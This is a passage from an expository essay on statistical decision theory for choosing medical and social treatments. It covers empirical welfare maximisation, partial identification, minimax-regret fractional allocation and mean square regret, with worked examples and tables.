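| 35 | b | no |
| 42 | a | yes |
| 48 | b | yes |
| 55 | a | no |
| 61 | b | yes |
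| 68 | a | yes |
| 74 | b | no |

A rule's estimated recovery rate is twice the number of recoveries among patients whose treatment agrees with the rule, divided by eight. The estimate for giving everyone a is 3 × 2/8, or 75 per cent, and the estimate for giving everyone b is 50 per cent. The best age cut-off is anywhere between 42 and 48. The estimate for giving b to people above it is 100 per cent, because the patients aged 30, 42, 48 and 61 all received the treatment the rule assigns them and recovered.

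A planner who may choose any rule can get an even higher estimate. Giving b only to people aged 48 or 61 adds the recovery at 68 and raises the estimated recovery rate to an impossible 125 per cent. This rule fits chance variation in the results of eight patients. An age cut-off prevents much of this overfitting because everyone above it receives the same treatment, which forces the planner to pool patients of different ages.

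Kitagawa and Tetenov measure the flexibility of a class by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, v, which is the largest number of people to whom the class's rules can assign treatments in every possible pattern. For rules that give b above an age cut-off, v is 1, because no such rule can give b to a 40-year-old but not to a 60-year-old. *Policy Learning under Endogeneity Using Instrumental Variables* (2022) lists two common cases, a VC dimension of d for classes that set a threshold for each of d covariates and d + 1 for classes that add up the covariates into a score with a cut-off.

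Let M be the distance between the highest and lowest possible outcome, n the number of patients, and κ the smallest probability with which anyone in the trial could receive either treatment. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that

maximum regret ≤ C · (M/κ) · √(v/n),

where C is a constant that is the same for every problem. They also prove that if n is at least 16v, no method of choosing from the data can have a maximum regret below about 0.03 · M · √(v/n). Since both limits contain √(v/n), no other method can make maximum regret fall faster as the trial grows. A planner who moves from an age cut-off to a score with eleven covariates raises v from 1 to 12, and needs twelve times as many patients for the same guarantee.

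The two limits are too far apart to help decide how large a trial should be. With a coin-toss trial of 1,000 patients and a score that uses two covariates, the lower limit is 0.0016, about one or two recoveries per thousand people, and the upper limit depends on C. A simple case shows how loose the lower limit can be. If there are K equally common groups and the planner may choose each group's treatment separately, v is K, and empirical welfare maximisation is the conditional empirical success rule. With equal numbers on each treatment in each group, its maximum regret is about 0.17 · √(K/n), almost six times the lower limit.

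### The best rule in the class and the best rule of all

This guarantee covers even the most flexible trials and the strangest patterns of response. It is consistent with Stoye's result that a planner who assumes nothing about the groups can learn nothing about one from another, because Kitagawa and Tetenov define regret differently. They compare the chosen rule with the best rule in the class, whereas Manski and Stoye compare it with the best rule of all, which gives every group its better treatment.

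Suppose a third of patients are young, a third middle-aged and a third old. Compared with treatment a, treatment b raises the recovery rate by 0.3 for the middle-aged and lowers it by 0.3 for everyone else. The best rule gives b only to the middle-aged, which raises the average recovery rate by 0.1 compared with giving everyone a. But a planner who can only set an age above which people receive b can't do better than giving everyone a. Giving b to the middle-aged and the old leaves the average unchanged, and giving it to only the old or to everyone lowers the average by 0.1. As the trial grows, the planner's regret against the best age cut-off falls to zero, but regret against the best rule of all falls only to 0.1.

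Regret against the best possible rule is the sum of two parts. Approximation error, a term Opocher uses following Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan, is the welfare lost by restricting the choice to a class of rules, and it remains even with unlimited data. Estimation error is the welfare lost within the class because the sample is finite. A richer class reduces approximation error but increases estimation error. The guarantee for empirical welfare maximisation covers only estimation error.

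Opocher suggests choosing the benchmark by asking what the planner would do with unlimited resources. A welfare office that must by law use a published points score would still use one, so the right benchmark is the best rule in that class. A hospital that uses an age cut-off only because its trial was small would drop it if it had more data, so its regret should include the approximation error. If the hospital reports only regret within the class, its crude rule will look safer than it is.

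*Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (2016), by Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan, gives such a planner a way to choose the class. The planner orders the classes from simple to complex, finds the best rule in each, and subtracts from its estimated welfare a penalty that grows with the complexity of the class. The planner then picks the rule with the highest result. In one version, the planner compares the rules by their welfare on held-out data, minus a small further penalty. The method has an upper bound on maximum regret, which partly answers Dominitz and Manski's complaint that held-out testing has no basis in decision theory. If the best rule belongs to one of a finite list of classes, maximum regret falls with sample size at nearly the rate it would if the planner had known which class to use.

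### Data without a trial, and newer extensions

Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that the planner knows each person's probability of receiving each treatment, which is true in a trial but not in hospital records. In 2021 Susan Athey and Stefan Wager extended the method to observational data. The planner first estimates the outcome to expect for each kind of person under each treatment and the probability that such a person receives it. For each person in the data, the planner then takes the predicted effect of treatment and corrects it for the error in that person's predicted outcome, giving the error more weight if the treatment they received was unlikely for them. The planner makes both estimates from other people's records, so that nobody's own outcome affects the prediction for them. The planner then chooses the rule in the class with the highest total corrected effect among the people it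 would treat.

This correction helps because the errors in the two estimates multiply. If each shrinks only at the slow rate n^(−1/4), their product shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), fast enough for regret to fall at about the same rate, √(v/n), as with trial data. But the planner has to believe that the recorded covariates include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome, or have a valid instrument. Opocher also points out that this is a weaker kind of guarantee than Kitagawa and Tetenov's, because it describes how regret falls as the sample grows but gives no limit on maximum regret over a fixed state space at the planner's actual sample size.

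Later papers each change one part of the problem. *Policy Learning under Endogeneity Using Instrumental Variables* considers a planner who can only choose whom to encourage to take a treatment. Opocher reports that Fang, Xi and Xie (2025) allow more than two treatments and that Ai, Fang and Xie (2026) allow a continuous dose, both with a data-driven choice of policy class. Ponomarev and Shi (2026) prove that a planner working with observational data can choose the policy class from the data and still have regret that falls as fast as any method can achieve.

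Opocher studies a covariate that the planner can measure only with error, such as a person's ability. Basing treatment on this noisy measure improves the choice only if the gain from distinguishing people outweighs both the measurement error and the added complexity of the rules. A planner with a fixed budget can therefore be better off paying for more accurate measurements than for more patients, or the reverse.

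The problem is harder when a person's outcome also depends on other people's treatment. For a vaccine, the planner must count the benefit to a person's contacts. Viviano (2024) estimates the welfare of each rule from people whose own treatment and whose neighbours' treatments match what the rule would produce. Few people match when everyone has many neighbours, so the bound on regret rises steeply with the largest number of neighbours anyone has. If that number has a fixed limit, regret falls in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as it does without spillovers. *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules on Networked Populations* (2026) uses the method to assign treatments across a whole network, and replaces the VC dimension with the Natarajan dimension, its counterpart for more than two options. This dimension stays bounded if the planner uses one scoring formula with a fixed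 number of features for everyone, so a large network doesn't by itself make the rule harder to learn.

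## When the data cannot show which treatment is better

Trials assign treatments at random, but in ordinary hospital care doctors and patients choose them, so the people on one treatment may differ from those on the other in ways that the records don't show. Even with a million such records, a planner may not know which treatment is better. Athey and Wager's method for observational data assumes that these unrecorded differences don't bias the comparison, which planners often cannot verify.

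A planner's ignorance can come from sampling error or from an identification problem, a distinction the economist Tjalling Koopmans drew in 1949. Sampling error arises because a finite sample differs from the population by chance, and it fades as the sample grows. An identification problem is the ignorance that would remain even with an unlimited sample. Under partial identification, unlimited data would narrow an unknown quantity only to a range. As Manski (2024) points out in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, more data of the same kind cannot shrink that range. To narrow it further, the planner needs a different kind of data or stronger assumptions.

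Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and half of a population received treatment a and half received b. The mean outcome was 0.4 among people on a and 0.6 among people on b. Let the records cover so many people that these figures are exact, which removes sampling error. The mean of a for the whole population is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (the mean that people on b would have had on a).

Nobody observed the last term, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The true mean of a is therefore between 0.2 and 0.7, and the true mean of b is between 0.3 and 0.8 by the same reasoning. Each range is 0.5 wide because half the population did not receive the treatment in question. The ranges overlap, so b could be better than a by as much as 0.6 or worse by as much as 0.4.

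These extremes are more plausible than they seem. Suppose doctors gave a, the stronger drug, to the sicker half of patients and b to the milder half. Among the sicker patients, 40 per cent recovered on a, but none would have recovered on b. Among the milder patients, 60 per cent recovered on b, but all would have recovered on a. Then a would cure 70 per cent of the population and b only 30 per cent, even though the recorded recovery rate is higher for b.

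### Why following the averages can fail

A planner who applies the empirical success rule to these records gives everyone b. If a is actually better by 0.4, collecting more records makes this mistake more likely. With ten people on each treatment, b has the better average 81 per cent of the time, so regret is 0.32. With a hundred on each, b has the better average about 99.8 per cent of the time, and regret is 0.40. In an ordinary trial, the chance of a mistake tends to zero as the sample grows in every state where the treatments differ, but with records like these it tends to one in every state where the observed ranking is the reverse of the true one. Maximum regret therefore need not shrink as records accumulate.

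The maximum regret of following the averages can be much higher than 0.4 if few people received one of the treatments. Suppose 99 per cent of patients received a, and 98 per cent of them recovered, while the 1 per cent who received b all recovered. A planner who follows the averages would switch everyone to b. But the records are compatible with a cure rate for b of 1 per cent, in which case the switch would lead to 97 fewer recoveries per hundred people.

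Researchers who compare such averages usually have a model in mind, a set of assumptions that turns the data into a single estimate. The common model here assumes that outcomes are missing at random, so that people who did not receive a treatment would have responded to it, on average, like those who did. Under this model the averages are unbiased, and the regret of following them shrinks to zero as the number of records grows. Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, where random assignment makes it true.

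A model can be false and still lead to good choices, so the planner needs to test more than whether it is true. Let S be the state space and S_m the model space, the smaller set of states in which the model's assumptions hold. Manski proposes judging as-if optimisation with the model by its maximum regret over S. Maximum regret over S_m, which is what most theorems about estimators amount to, only shows how well it works if the model is right. For example, assuming that outcomes are missing at random gives low maximum regret over S_m but very high maximum regret over an S that allows any pattern of missing outcomes.

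Many assumptions lie between these two positions. Suppose the planner believes that the unseen mean for each treatment is within λ of the observed one. The mean of a is then 0.4 give or take λ/2, the mean of b is 0.6 give or take λ/2, and b is better by 0.2 give or take λ. If λ is no more than 0.2, b is at least as good as a in every state that remains possible, so it is safe to choose the treatment with the higher observed average. A researcher can therefore defend choosing b by arguing only that the unseen and observed means differ by at most 0.2 for each treatment, which is a much weaker assumption than missing at random.

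Ranges from different sources can also be combined. In one of Manski's examples, three clinicians' records limit the survival rate under a treatment to 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If their patients would respond alike, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The lower limit comes from the widest range, and leaving out the narrowest would not change the result.

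A planner can use a wide range if different people can receive different treatments, although many researchers dislike wide ranges. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested that survey analysts allow for the worst answers non-respondents might have given, but Cochran later dropped the idea because the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

### Splitting the population

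For the records with means of 0.4 and 0.6, and with no assumption about the missing outcomes, maximum regret is 0.4 if everyone gets b and 0.6 if everyone gets a. The planner could instead give b to a randomly chosen share q of the population and a to the rest. If a is better, the people given b lose up to 0.4 on average, so regret is at most 0.4q. If b is better, the people given a lose up to 0.6 on average, so regret is at most 0.6(1 − q). The larger of these two limits is smallest when they are equal, at q = 0.6. Maximum regret is then 0.24, compared with 0.4 when everyone gets b.

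In general, let M_a be the most by which a could be better, and M_b the most by which b could be. The share that minimises maximum regret is

q = M_b / (M_a + M_b),

and maximum regret is M_a·M_b / (M_a + M_b). Manski published this formula for fractional allocation in 2007. The result is always below the smaller of M_a and M_b, which is the best that a planner can do without splitting. Manski compares splitting to not putting all one's eggs in one basket, since it guarantees some loss but limits how large the loss can be. A planner who must treat everyone alike could toss a coin weighted 60 to 40 for the whole population, which has the same regret on average.

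Planners with other criteria would not split. The maximin planner gives everyone b in this example, because b's lowest possible mean is 0.3 and a's is 0.2. A Bayesian planner gives everyone whichever treatment has the higher expected mean under the prior. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2023) notes that the prior matters far more here than in a trial. Data never update beliefs about the part that remains unidentified, so two Bayesians with different priors may still disagree after seeing unlimited records.

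### One record is as good as a million

Manski's formula has an odd consequence for sample size. With outcomes between 0 and 1 and no assumption about the missing ones, M_a and M_b always add up to 1. The formula then simplifies to

q = P_b·m_b + P_a·(1 − m_a),

where P_a and P_b are the shares of people who received each treatment and m_a and m_b are their mean outcomes. If the outcome is recovery, q is the share of people who either recovered on b or failed to recover on a. In the exact rule for small trials, these are the people who count as votes for b.

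A planner who has only a sample can give b to the share of sampled people whose records count as votes for it. With one record, everyone gets b or everyone gets a. Over repeated samples of any size, the share on b averages exactly q. Regret depends only on this average, so in every state it is the same with one record as with a million. It never exceeds q(1 − q), so its maximum is 1/4, reached when q is one half. No rule can do better, because when q is one half the data are compatible with either treatment being better by 0.5, and any split leaves a possible loss of at least 1/4. Tossing a coin without any data has a maximum regret of 1/2, so a single record halves the maximum regret and further records don't reduce it.

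This looks like a defect in the criterion. Few people would accept that a health service should decide on one patient's record and ignore the other 999,999. One defence is that the result is correct for a planner who assumes nothing. The range of possible effects of b is then always one unit wide and includes zero, so no number of records could show which treatment is better. Such a planner needs treatments to be assigned at random. With one randomised patient, the same voting rule has a maximum regret of 1/8, half the lowest achievable with unlimited observational records.

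The defence also shows that it takes little to make the records valuable again. If λ is 0.1, the range for the effect is only 0.2 wide, and enough records with means of 0.4 and 0.6 would establish that b is better. Manski calls the no-assumption case very special, and does not claim that sample size is irrelevant in others. Opocher reports a more general complaint, that the states that determine maximum regret are often implausible. Opocher suggests recomputing the worst case after the data arrive, over the states that remain possible, but this would not help much here because the data give no information about the missing outcomes.

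Partial identification also changes what a large sample should achieve. Manski's earlier definition of uniform consistency required maximum regret to fall to zero as the sample grows. When even unlimited data cannot show which treatment is better, maximum regret cannot reach zero, so Manski proposes asking whether it falls to the level that a planner with unlimited data could reach. The voting rule reaches that level without needing a large sample.

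### Sampling error and possible bias together

Most decisions involve both kinds of ignorance, and neither is total. Suppose a health service has an estimate, X, of the effect of b from a trial in another country. X is normally distributed around μ, the true effect in that country, with standard error σ. The effect at home, θ, may differ from μ by up to k. Stoye solved this problem in 2012 for experiments of limited validity, and the same mathematics applies to hidden differences between patients who chose their treatments, with λ in place of k.

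Consider the planner who follows the sign of the estimate and gives everyone b if X is positive and a if it is negative. For any μ, the worst case in which b is better is θ = μ + k. The planner then wrongly chooses a with probability Φ(−μ/σ), so the largest regret at that μ is

(μ + k) · Φ(−μ/σ).

At μ = 0 this equals k/2, and no rule can do better there. The estimate has the same distribution whether θ is +k or −k, so any rule gives b to the same average share of people in both states, and loses at least k/2 in one of them. Whether k/2 is also the maximum for the sign-following planner depends on the slope at μ = 0, which is

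1/2 − k / (σ√(2π)).

As μ rises, a mistake causes a larger loss (the first term) but becomes less likely (the second term). The two terms cancel when k = σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ.

If k is smaller than 1.25σ, regret is rising at μ = 0 and peaks at a positive value, μ*. Following the sign of the estimate is then optimal, by the same kind of proof as in the trial with two patients. Suppose two states are equally likely, one with mean μ* and effect μ* + k, and its mirror image, with mean −μ* and effect −μ* − k. A positive estimate is more likely in the state where b is better, so the planner's best reply is to follow the sign. If k is larger than 1.25σ, regret peaks at a negative μ, where the trial's true mean and the treatment effect have opposite signs. The proof then fails, because the planner's best reply to that pair of states is to do the opposite of what the estimate suggests.

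More data can therefore make following the sign of the estimate worse. Suppose the outcome is recovery and k is 0.1, so the effect in the home population may differ from the trial's by up to ten recoveries per hundred people. The table uses the normal approximation and the largest possible standard error for each trial size.

| Patients per treatment | Standard error σ | Chance of choosing the worse treatment in the worst state | Maximum regret, following the sign | Lowest attainable |
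|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.316 | 29% | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 0.158 | 37% | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 78 | 0.080 | 50% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1,250 | 0.020 | 86% | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 98% | 0.088 | 0.050 |

Up to 78 patients per treatment, a larger trial lowers the maximum regret, and following the sign is the best rule. Beyond that, the maximum regret of following the sign rises again, towards 0.1, because a more precise trial makes the planner reject b more consistently when μ is slightly negative. If μ is −0.01, the effect at home could be +0.09, but a planner with 20,000 patients per treatment would reject b almost every time. With a small trial, the planner would choose b by chance nearly half the time.

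The best rule for large trials restores that hesitation. When k is above 1.25σ, one optimal rule gives b to the share

Φ(X / √(2k²/π − σ²)).

The share of people given b equals the probability that X would be positive after adding random noise with variance 2k²/π − σ². The noise raises the total standard error to k/1.25, the level at which following the sign is optimal and maximum regret is k/2. With k = 0.1, σ = 0.05 and an estimate of +0.03, the rule gives b to 68 per cent of people.

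Once σ is below k/1.25, a larger trial no longer reduces the lowest attainable maximum regret, but halving k halves it. A health service in that position should spend its money finding out how much its own patients differ from those in the trial.

The same condition determines when a planner can reasonably act on a false model. Suppose a planner assumes that a trial of 145 patients per treatment is exactly valid for local patients, when the effect among them could differ by up to 0.02. Since 0.02 is well below 1.25 standard errors, acting on the estimate as if it were unbiased still minimizes maximum regret. The maximum regret is 0.015, compared with 0.010 if the assumption were true.

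### Too many optimal rules

Montiel Olea and colleagues analyse a large class of problems that includes the normal case. They show that the usual criteria settle little when the data give only a range for the treatment effect, and prove that every rule is admissible. In a trial with one unknown cure rate, only threshold rules are admissible, but here even a rule that adopts b only when the estimate is strongly negative is admissible.

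To see why, take two rules and any μ for which θ could have either sign. If one rule gives b to more people on average, it does better when θ is positive and worse when θ is negative. So a rule can do at least as well as another in every state only if both give b to the same average share at each such μ. With normally distributed estimates, two rules that agree on this average throughout a range of μ must be the same. The argument depends on the distribution of the errors. If the estimate and θ were both always within 1 of μ, an estimate above 2 would prove that b is better. Tossing a coin regardless of the data would then be inadmissible, because the planner could do better by always choosing b when the estimate is above 2.

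Maximin is no help either, since it again leads the planner to ignore the data. Minimax regret does use the data, but when k is large enough relative to σ it has infinitely many solutions. Besides the rule with added noise, the planner can use a rule that is a straight line between two cut-offs. It gives nobody b if X is below −ρ, everybody b if X is above ρ, and a share of (X + ρ)/(2ρ) in between, where ρ is the positive solution of

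ρ = k · [1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)].

Any mixture of these two rules is also optimal. Every optimal rule that gives b to more people as the estimate rises, including these, splits the population after some results. With k = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, ρ is about 0.094. After an estimate of +0.03, the straight-line rule gives b to 66 per cent of people and the rule with added noise gives it to 68 per cent. After an estimate of +0.10, the straight-line rule gives b to everyone, while the rule with added noise keeps 5 per cent on a.

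Both rules have the same maximum regret, but the straight-line rule is more sensible. Suppose the trial is so large that the planner knows μ exactly, and it is 0.1. With k = 0.1, b cannot be worse than a, and the straight-line rule gives everyone b. The rule with added noise still gives a to one person in ten, which loses up to two recoveries per hundred people.

Maximum regret doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the worst μ, which is zero for both rules. Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore propose profiled regret, which is the largest regret at each value of a quantity that the data can reveal, such as μ. For a wide range of k and σ, the straight-line rule has lower profiled regret than the rule with added noise at every μ except zero, where they tie. Tossing a coin regardless of the data also ties at zero in these problems but is worse everywhere else, so profiled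 regret rules it out even though admissibility does not. Montiel Olea and colleagues leave the researcher to choose which quantity to profile.

The straight-line rule has another advantage for a planner who dislikes treating similar people differently. Among optimal rules that rise smoothly and symmetrically with the estimate, it splits the population over the narrowest range of results. It can therefore show how much hidden bias a planner can tolerate before hedging. The usual check asks how large k must be before the true effect could have the opposite sign to the estimate, and the answer is simply the size of the estimate. The straight-line rule gives everyone b as long as k is below

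X / [1 − 2Φ(−X/σ)].

If the estimate is two standard errors above zero, this limit is 2.1σ, close to the usual 2σ. If the estimate is only half a standard error above zero, the limit is 1.3σ instead of 0.5σ. A study that looks fragile by the usual check may therefore still justify giving everyone the treatment, because sampling error already makes the sign doubtful and a modest bias adds little to that doubt.

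Planners often have several trials, from places that resemble their own to different degrees. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that if the possible bias of the closest trial is below 1.25 times its standard error, the planner should combine it with others that are similar enough. Above that threshold, the optimal rules they derive use the closest trial alone, however precise the others are.

### Averaging over what the data can reveal

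Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide instead take the worst case only over what the data cannot reveal, here θ given μ, and average over what the data can reveal, here μ. The planner computes each treatment's largest regret at each value of μ, averages it over the plausible values of μ, and picks the treatment with the smaller average. The plausible values can come from a Bayesian posterior distribution or from the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many resampled copies of the data. In large samples, the choice of prior for μ is unimportant, and the method works for many problems in which nobody can compute the minimax-regret rule.

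Its main target is as-if choice with estimated bounds, in which the planner puts the estimates into the formulas for the range and treats the result as exact. The two methods differ when the bounds have kinks, as they do when the planner takes the overlap of several ranges. Christensen and colleagues illustrate this with 14 randomised trials of job training in various countries, and ask whether to offer a programme to young German men and women in 2010. Each trial gives a range for the effect in Germany, and the range is wider when the trial's participants and economy are less similar to the German case. The lower end of the overlap is the highest of the 14 lower ends.

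For young men, the two highest estimates were −0.319, from an American trial, and −0.330, from a Brazilian one. The gap between them is much smaller than the typical standard error of 0.034. Acting as if the estimated range were exact leads the planner to refuse the programme. Averaging leads the planner to offer it, because when two estimates are nearly tied and both are uncertain, the larger of the two true values is on average higher than the larger estimate. For young women, the highest estimates were further apart, and both methods lead the planner to offer the programme.

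The example is less persuasive than the theory. Christensen and colleagues had to let the effect vary ten times as strongly with differences between countries as Ishihara and Kitagawa had in their earlier analysis, because otherwise the 14 ranges had no point in common. Many statisticians would also distrust the averaging, because the highest of several noisy estimates already tends to exceed the highest true value, and averaging raises it further. The method is still optimal by its own criterion, which averages performance over all the values of μ near the truth and does not require unbiased estimates of the bounds.

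The two criteria can also disagree when the bounds have no kinks. In the normal case, the average of the largest regrets is smaller for b whenever X is positive. Christensen and colleagues' planner, who must give everyone the same treatment, therefore chooses b when X is positive and the other treatment when X is negative. With a very large trial, this rule has almost twice the maximum regret of the best split. Their criterion does not penalise this, because it compares the planner with someone who knows μ but not θ and must also treat everyone alike.

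### Acting on an estimated range

The formulas for the normal case assume that the estimate is exactly normal and that σ is known, and real data satisfy neither assumption. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, justify using the formulas for large samples that don't meet these assumptions. If k stays fixed while the sample grows, sampling error disappears in the limit, and many rules reach the same maximum regret, so maximum regret gives no basis for choosing between them. They therefore let k shrink at the rate 1/√n, much as Hirano and Porter let the effect shrink in an ordinary trial. The limit is then the normal problem, with the same switch at 1.25 standard errors. They advise the planner to follow the estimate's sign if the possible bias is tiny. If the sample is so large that only the bias matters, they advise estimating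 the range and acting as if the estimate were exact.

This second kind of as-if choice differs from following the sign, because the planner puts a range into the allocation formula and not a single number. In the normal case the estimated range for the effect runs from X − k to X + k, and the formula gives b to the share

(X + k) / (2k),

or to everyone if X is above k and to nobody if X is below −k. With k = 0.1 and an estimate of +0.03, the share is 65 per cent, almost the same as under the two optimal rules.

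The rule ignores σ, yet its maximum regret is close to the lowest attainable at every trial size. The gap is largest, at just under 3 per cent, when k is 0.8 of a standard error, where following the sign is exactly optimal. When k is twice the standard error, the gap is within a tenth of one per cent. Following the sign, by contrast, can be nearly 100 per cent worse than the best rule. A planner who estimates the range and is willing to split the population therefore doesn't need to know whether k is above or below the switch at 1.25σ.

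The planner needs to know k, but no trial supplies it. Suppose the planner sets k at 0.05 when the effect at home can in fact differ from μ by as much as 0.1. If a very large trial has μ just below −0.05, the planner gives everyone a, although b could be better by almost 0.05. If μ is zero, the planner still splits the population evenly and loses at most 0.05, which is the lowest maximum loss attainable. Using the estimated range is also no longer near-optimal when its ends are the highest or lowest of several noisy numbers, as in the job-training trials. In such cases the planner has to choose between the criteria.

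## When average regret is not the right measure

Because regret is an average over samples, it does not show how much the loss varies from one sample to another. Suppose b cures 20 more patients per hundred than a. One planner uses a rule that gives everyone b in 95 per cent of trials and a in the other 5 per cent, and so usually loses nothing but occasionally loses 20 recoveries per hundred people. A second planner gives b to 95 per cent of people and a to the rest, whatever the trial shows, and so always loses one recovery per hundred. Regret is 0.01 in both cases.

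A planner who makes only one such choice might reasonably prefer the sure small loss. Wald's theory can't reflect this preference because it evaluates rules only by their mean loss. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, see no compelling reason to rely on the mean alone. They suspect that this practice became standard because statisticians at the time habitually summarised distributions by their means, and because the axioms behind expected utility seemed more convincing then than they do now.

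### Squaring the regret

In a February 2026 *Biometrika* article, Kitagawa and colleagues propose squaring the loss in each sample before averaging. The result, mean square regret, equals the square of ordinary regret plus the variance of the loss. It is 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002 for the first planner and 0.01² = 0.0001 for the second, a twentyfold difference.

Squaring makes it worthwhile to split the population. Take any all-or-nothing rule, and suppose that in some state the planner picks the worse treatment with probability e and then loses d. Now let the planner always move a share λ of people to the treatment that the rule rejects. Mean square regret changes from e·d² to

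e(1 − λ)²d² + (1 − e)λ²d²,

which is smaller whenever λ is less than 2e. The move slightly reduces a large loss, which matters a lot after squaring, and adds a small loss, which hardly matters. If no possible effect exceeds two standard errors, a planner who follows the sign of a normal estimate errs at least 2.3 per cent of the time. Moving 4 per cent of people to the other treatment then lowers mean square regret for every effect except zero. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that, for a common family of distributions with bounded effects, every cut-off rule is inadmissible under this criterion. Under ordinary regret, Karlin and Rubin's theorem gives the opposite result.

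The best share depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose the planner believes, after seeing the data, that b is better by d with probability P and worse by d otherwise. Giving b to a share q has an expected squared loss of

P(1 − q)²d² + (1 − P)q²d²,

which is smallest at q = P. Without the squares, the expression is a straight line in q, so the planner does best by giving everyone the treatment that is more likely to be better.

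The minimax version needs no prior of the planner's own. For a normal estimate X with standard error σ, the least favourable prior puts equal weight on effects of +1.23σ and −1.23σ. The estimate is exp(2 × 1.23 × X/σ) times as likely under the first effect as under the second. Converting these odds into a probability gives the share of people who should receive b:

q = exp(2τ\*X/σ) / [exp(2τ\*X/σ) + 1], with τ\* ≈ 1.23.

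This is a logit function of the estimate. In the trial where five of ten patients recovered on a and seven of ten on b, X/σ is about 0.93, so the exponent is 2.3 and the share given b is 91 per cent. If only six had recovered on b, the share would be 75 per cent. The empirical success rule gives everyone b after either result.

The logit rule also responds less abruptly to a single patient's outcome. In an example from Kitagawa and colleagues, a treatment succeeds 100 times and fails 99 times, and the planner adopts it if successes outnumber failures. If one success had been a failure, the planner would switch from treating everybody to treating nobody. Under the logit rule, the share treated would fall from 54 to 46 per cent.

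| | Empirical success rule | Logit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret | 0.17σ | 0.21σ |
| Maximum mean square regret | 0.166σ² | 0.120σ² |
| Regret when the effect is σ | 0.16σ | 0.21σ |
| Chance of losing more than 95 per cent of that effect | 16% | 1.4% |

A planner who uses the empirical success rule needs nearly 40 per cent more patients to match the logit rule's maximum mean square regret, while one who uses the logit rule needs about 50 per cent more to match the empirical success rule's maximum regret. A 5 per cent significance test does badly by both measures, and needs about twelve times as many patients as the logit rule to reach the same mean square regret.

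A defender of ordinary regret has a good answer to the example of the two planners. Each person has a 5 per cent chance of receiving the worse treatment under either planner, so patients have no reason to prefer one to the other. The planners differ only in whether everyone receives the worse treatment at once. That difference matters less to a health service that makes many separate choices. If it made a hundred independent choices like the first planner's, it would lose one recovery per hundred people on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.4. Squaring the loss from each choice separately penalises the service for a risk it has already spread across its choices.

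The power of two is also hard to justify, except that it makes the mathematics easier. In the two-point case above, a planner who is 90 per cent sure that b is better gives it to 90 per cent of people if regret is squared, 75 per cent if it is cubed, and 99 per cent if it is raised to the power 1.5. The economist Takashi Hayashi's axioms allow any power above one.

Kitagawa and colleagues can reply that splitting the population also provides new evidence, because people receive different treatments at random. They also suggest that researchers report the share as a measure of the strength of the evidence, in place of a p-value, even if nobody splits the population. Montiel Olea and colleagues arrive at randomised rules for a different reason, to hedge against hidden bias when even unlimited data would leave the better treatment in doubt.

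### Unequal regret and unequal welfare

The same penalty can apply to differences between people instead of between samples. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2025), in *Leave No One Undermined*, consider a German mentoring programme for disadvantaged adolescents. It improved the job prospects of those from the poorest families and harmed the others. Suppose the planner cannot choose participants by family background, perhaps because the law forbids it. The average effect is positive, so a planner who minimises average regret enrols everyone.

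| Share enrolled | Regret, poorest families | Regret, other families | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

A planner who squares each group's regret enrols 88 per cent, and one who cubes it enrols 82 per cent. These shares would be right even with unlimited data, because the conflict is between groups. A defender of average regret can point out that going from 100 to 88 per cent lowers the average outcome of adolescents from the poorest families by 0.08 and raises that of the others by only 0.03. Squaring or cubing regret evens out how far each group falls short of its own best outcome, which can mean taking more from the group that already had less. A planner who wants to help the poorest could instead give their outcomes more weight in the welfare measure and keep averaging.

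Squared regret also depends only on the size of the loss, not on how well people do. In 2007 Manski and Tetenov proposed that cautious planners instead apply a concave function to welfare and then compute ordinary regret. With the function 2x − x², losing ten recoveries per hundred gives a regret of 0.17 if the best treatment cures 20 per cent of patients and 0.03 if it cures 90 per cent. Squared regret is 0.01 in both cases. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that no concave function of welfare reproduces squared regret in every state, so a planner has to decide whether to fear low welfare or a large shortfall from the best treatment. A planner who fears low welfare can still use average regret, computed on the transformed welfare.

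### Comparing whole distributions

In a later article, Manski and Tetenov study which rules a planner can reject without taking any position on risk. In each state, a rule produces a distribution of welfare across samples. One distribution stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of welfare, and a higher chance of reaching some level. A rule is inadmissible by this standard if some other rule's distribution is the same or dominates in every state, and dominates in at least one. Any planner who prefers more welfare to less can reject an inadmissible rule, because the other rule does at least as well on the mean, on any quantile and on the mean of any increasing function of welfare.

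Manski and Tetenov show that, among all-or-nothing rules, the new definition excludes exactly the same ones as Wald's. Under such a rule, welfare in a given state can take only two values, one for each treatment, so its whole distribution depends on the probability of error. Both definitions exclude the rule in Wald's example that follows the sign of the median, because it leads to more mistakes than following the average.

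The new definition excludes fewer rules when fractional rules are allowed. When the estimate is normally distributed, a planner needs to consider only rules under which the share receiving b never falls as the estimate rises. Any other rule can be replaced by one that produces the same distribution of shares when the treatments are equally good, but assigns the smallest shares to the lowest estimates and the largest to the highest. Compared with the original, the new rule produces larger shares more often when b is better, because high estimates are then more common, and smaller shares more often when a is better. For example, tossing a coin for the whole population would be replaced by giving everyone b if the estimate is positive and a if it is negative. When b is better by one standard error, the planner then chooses it 84 per cent of the time instead of 50.

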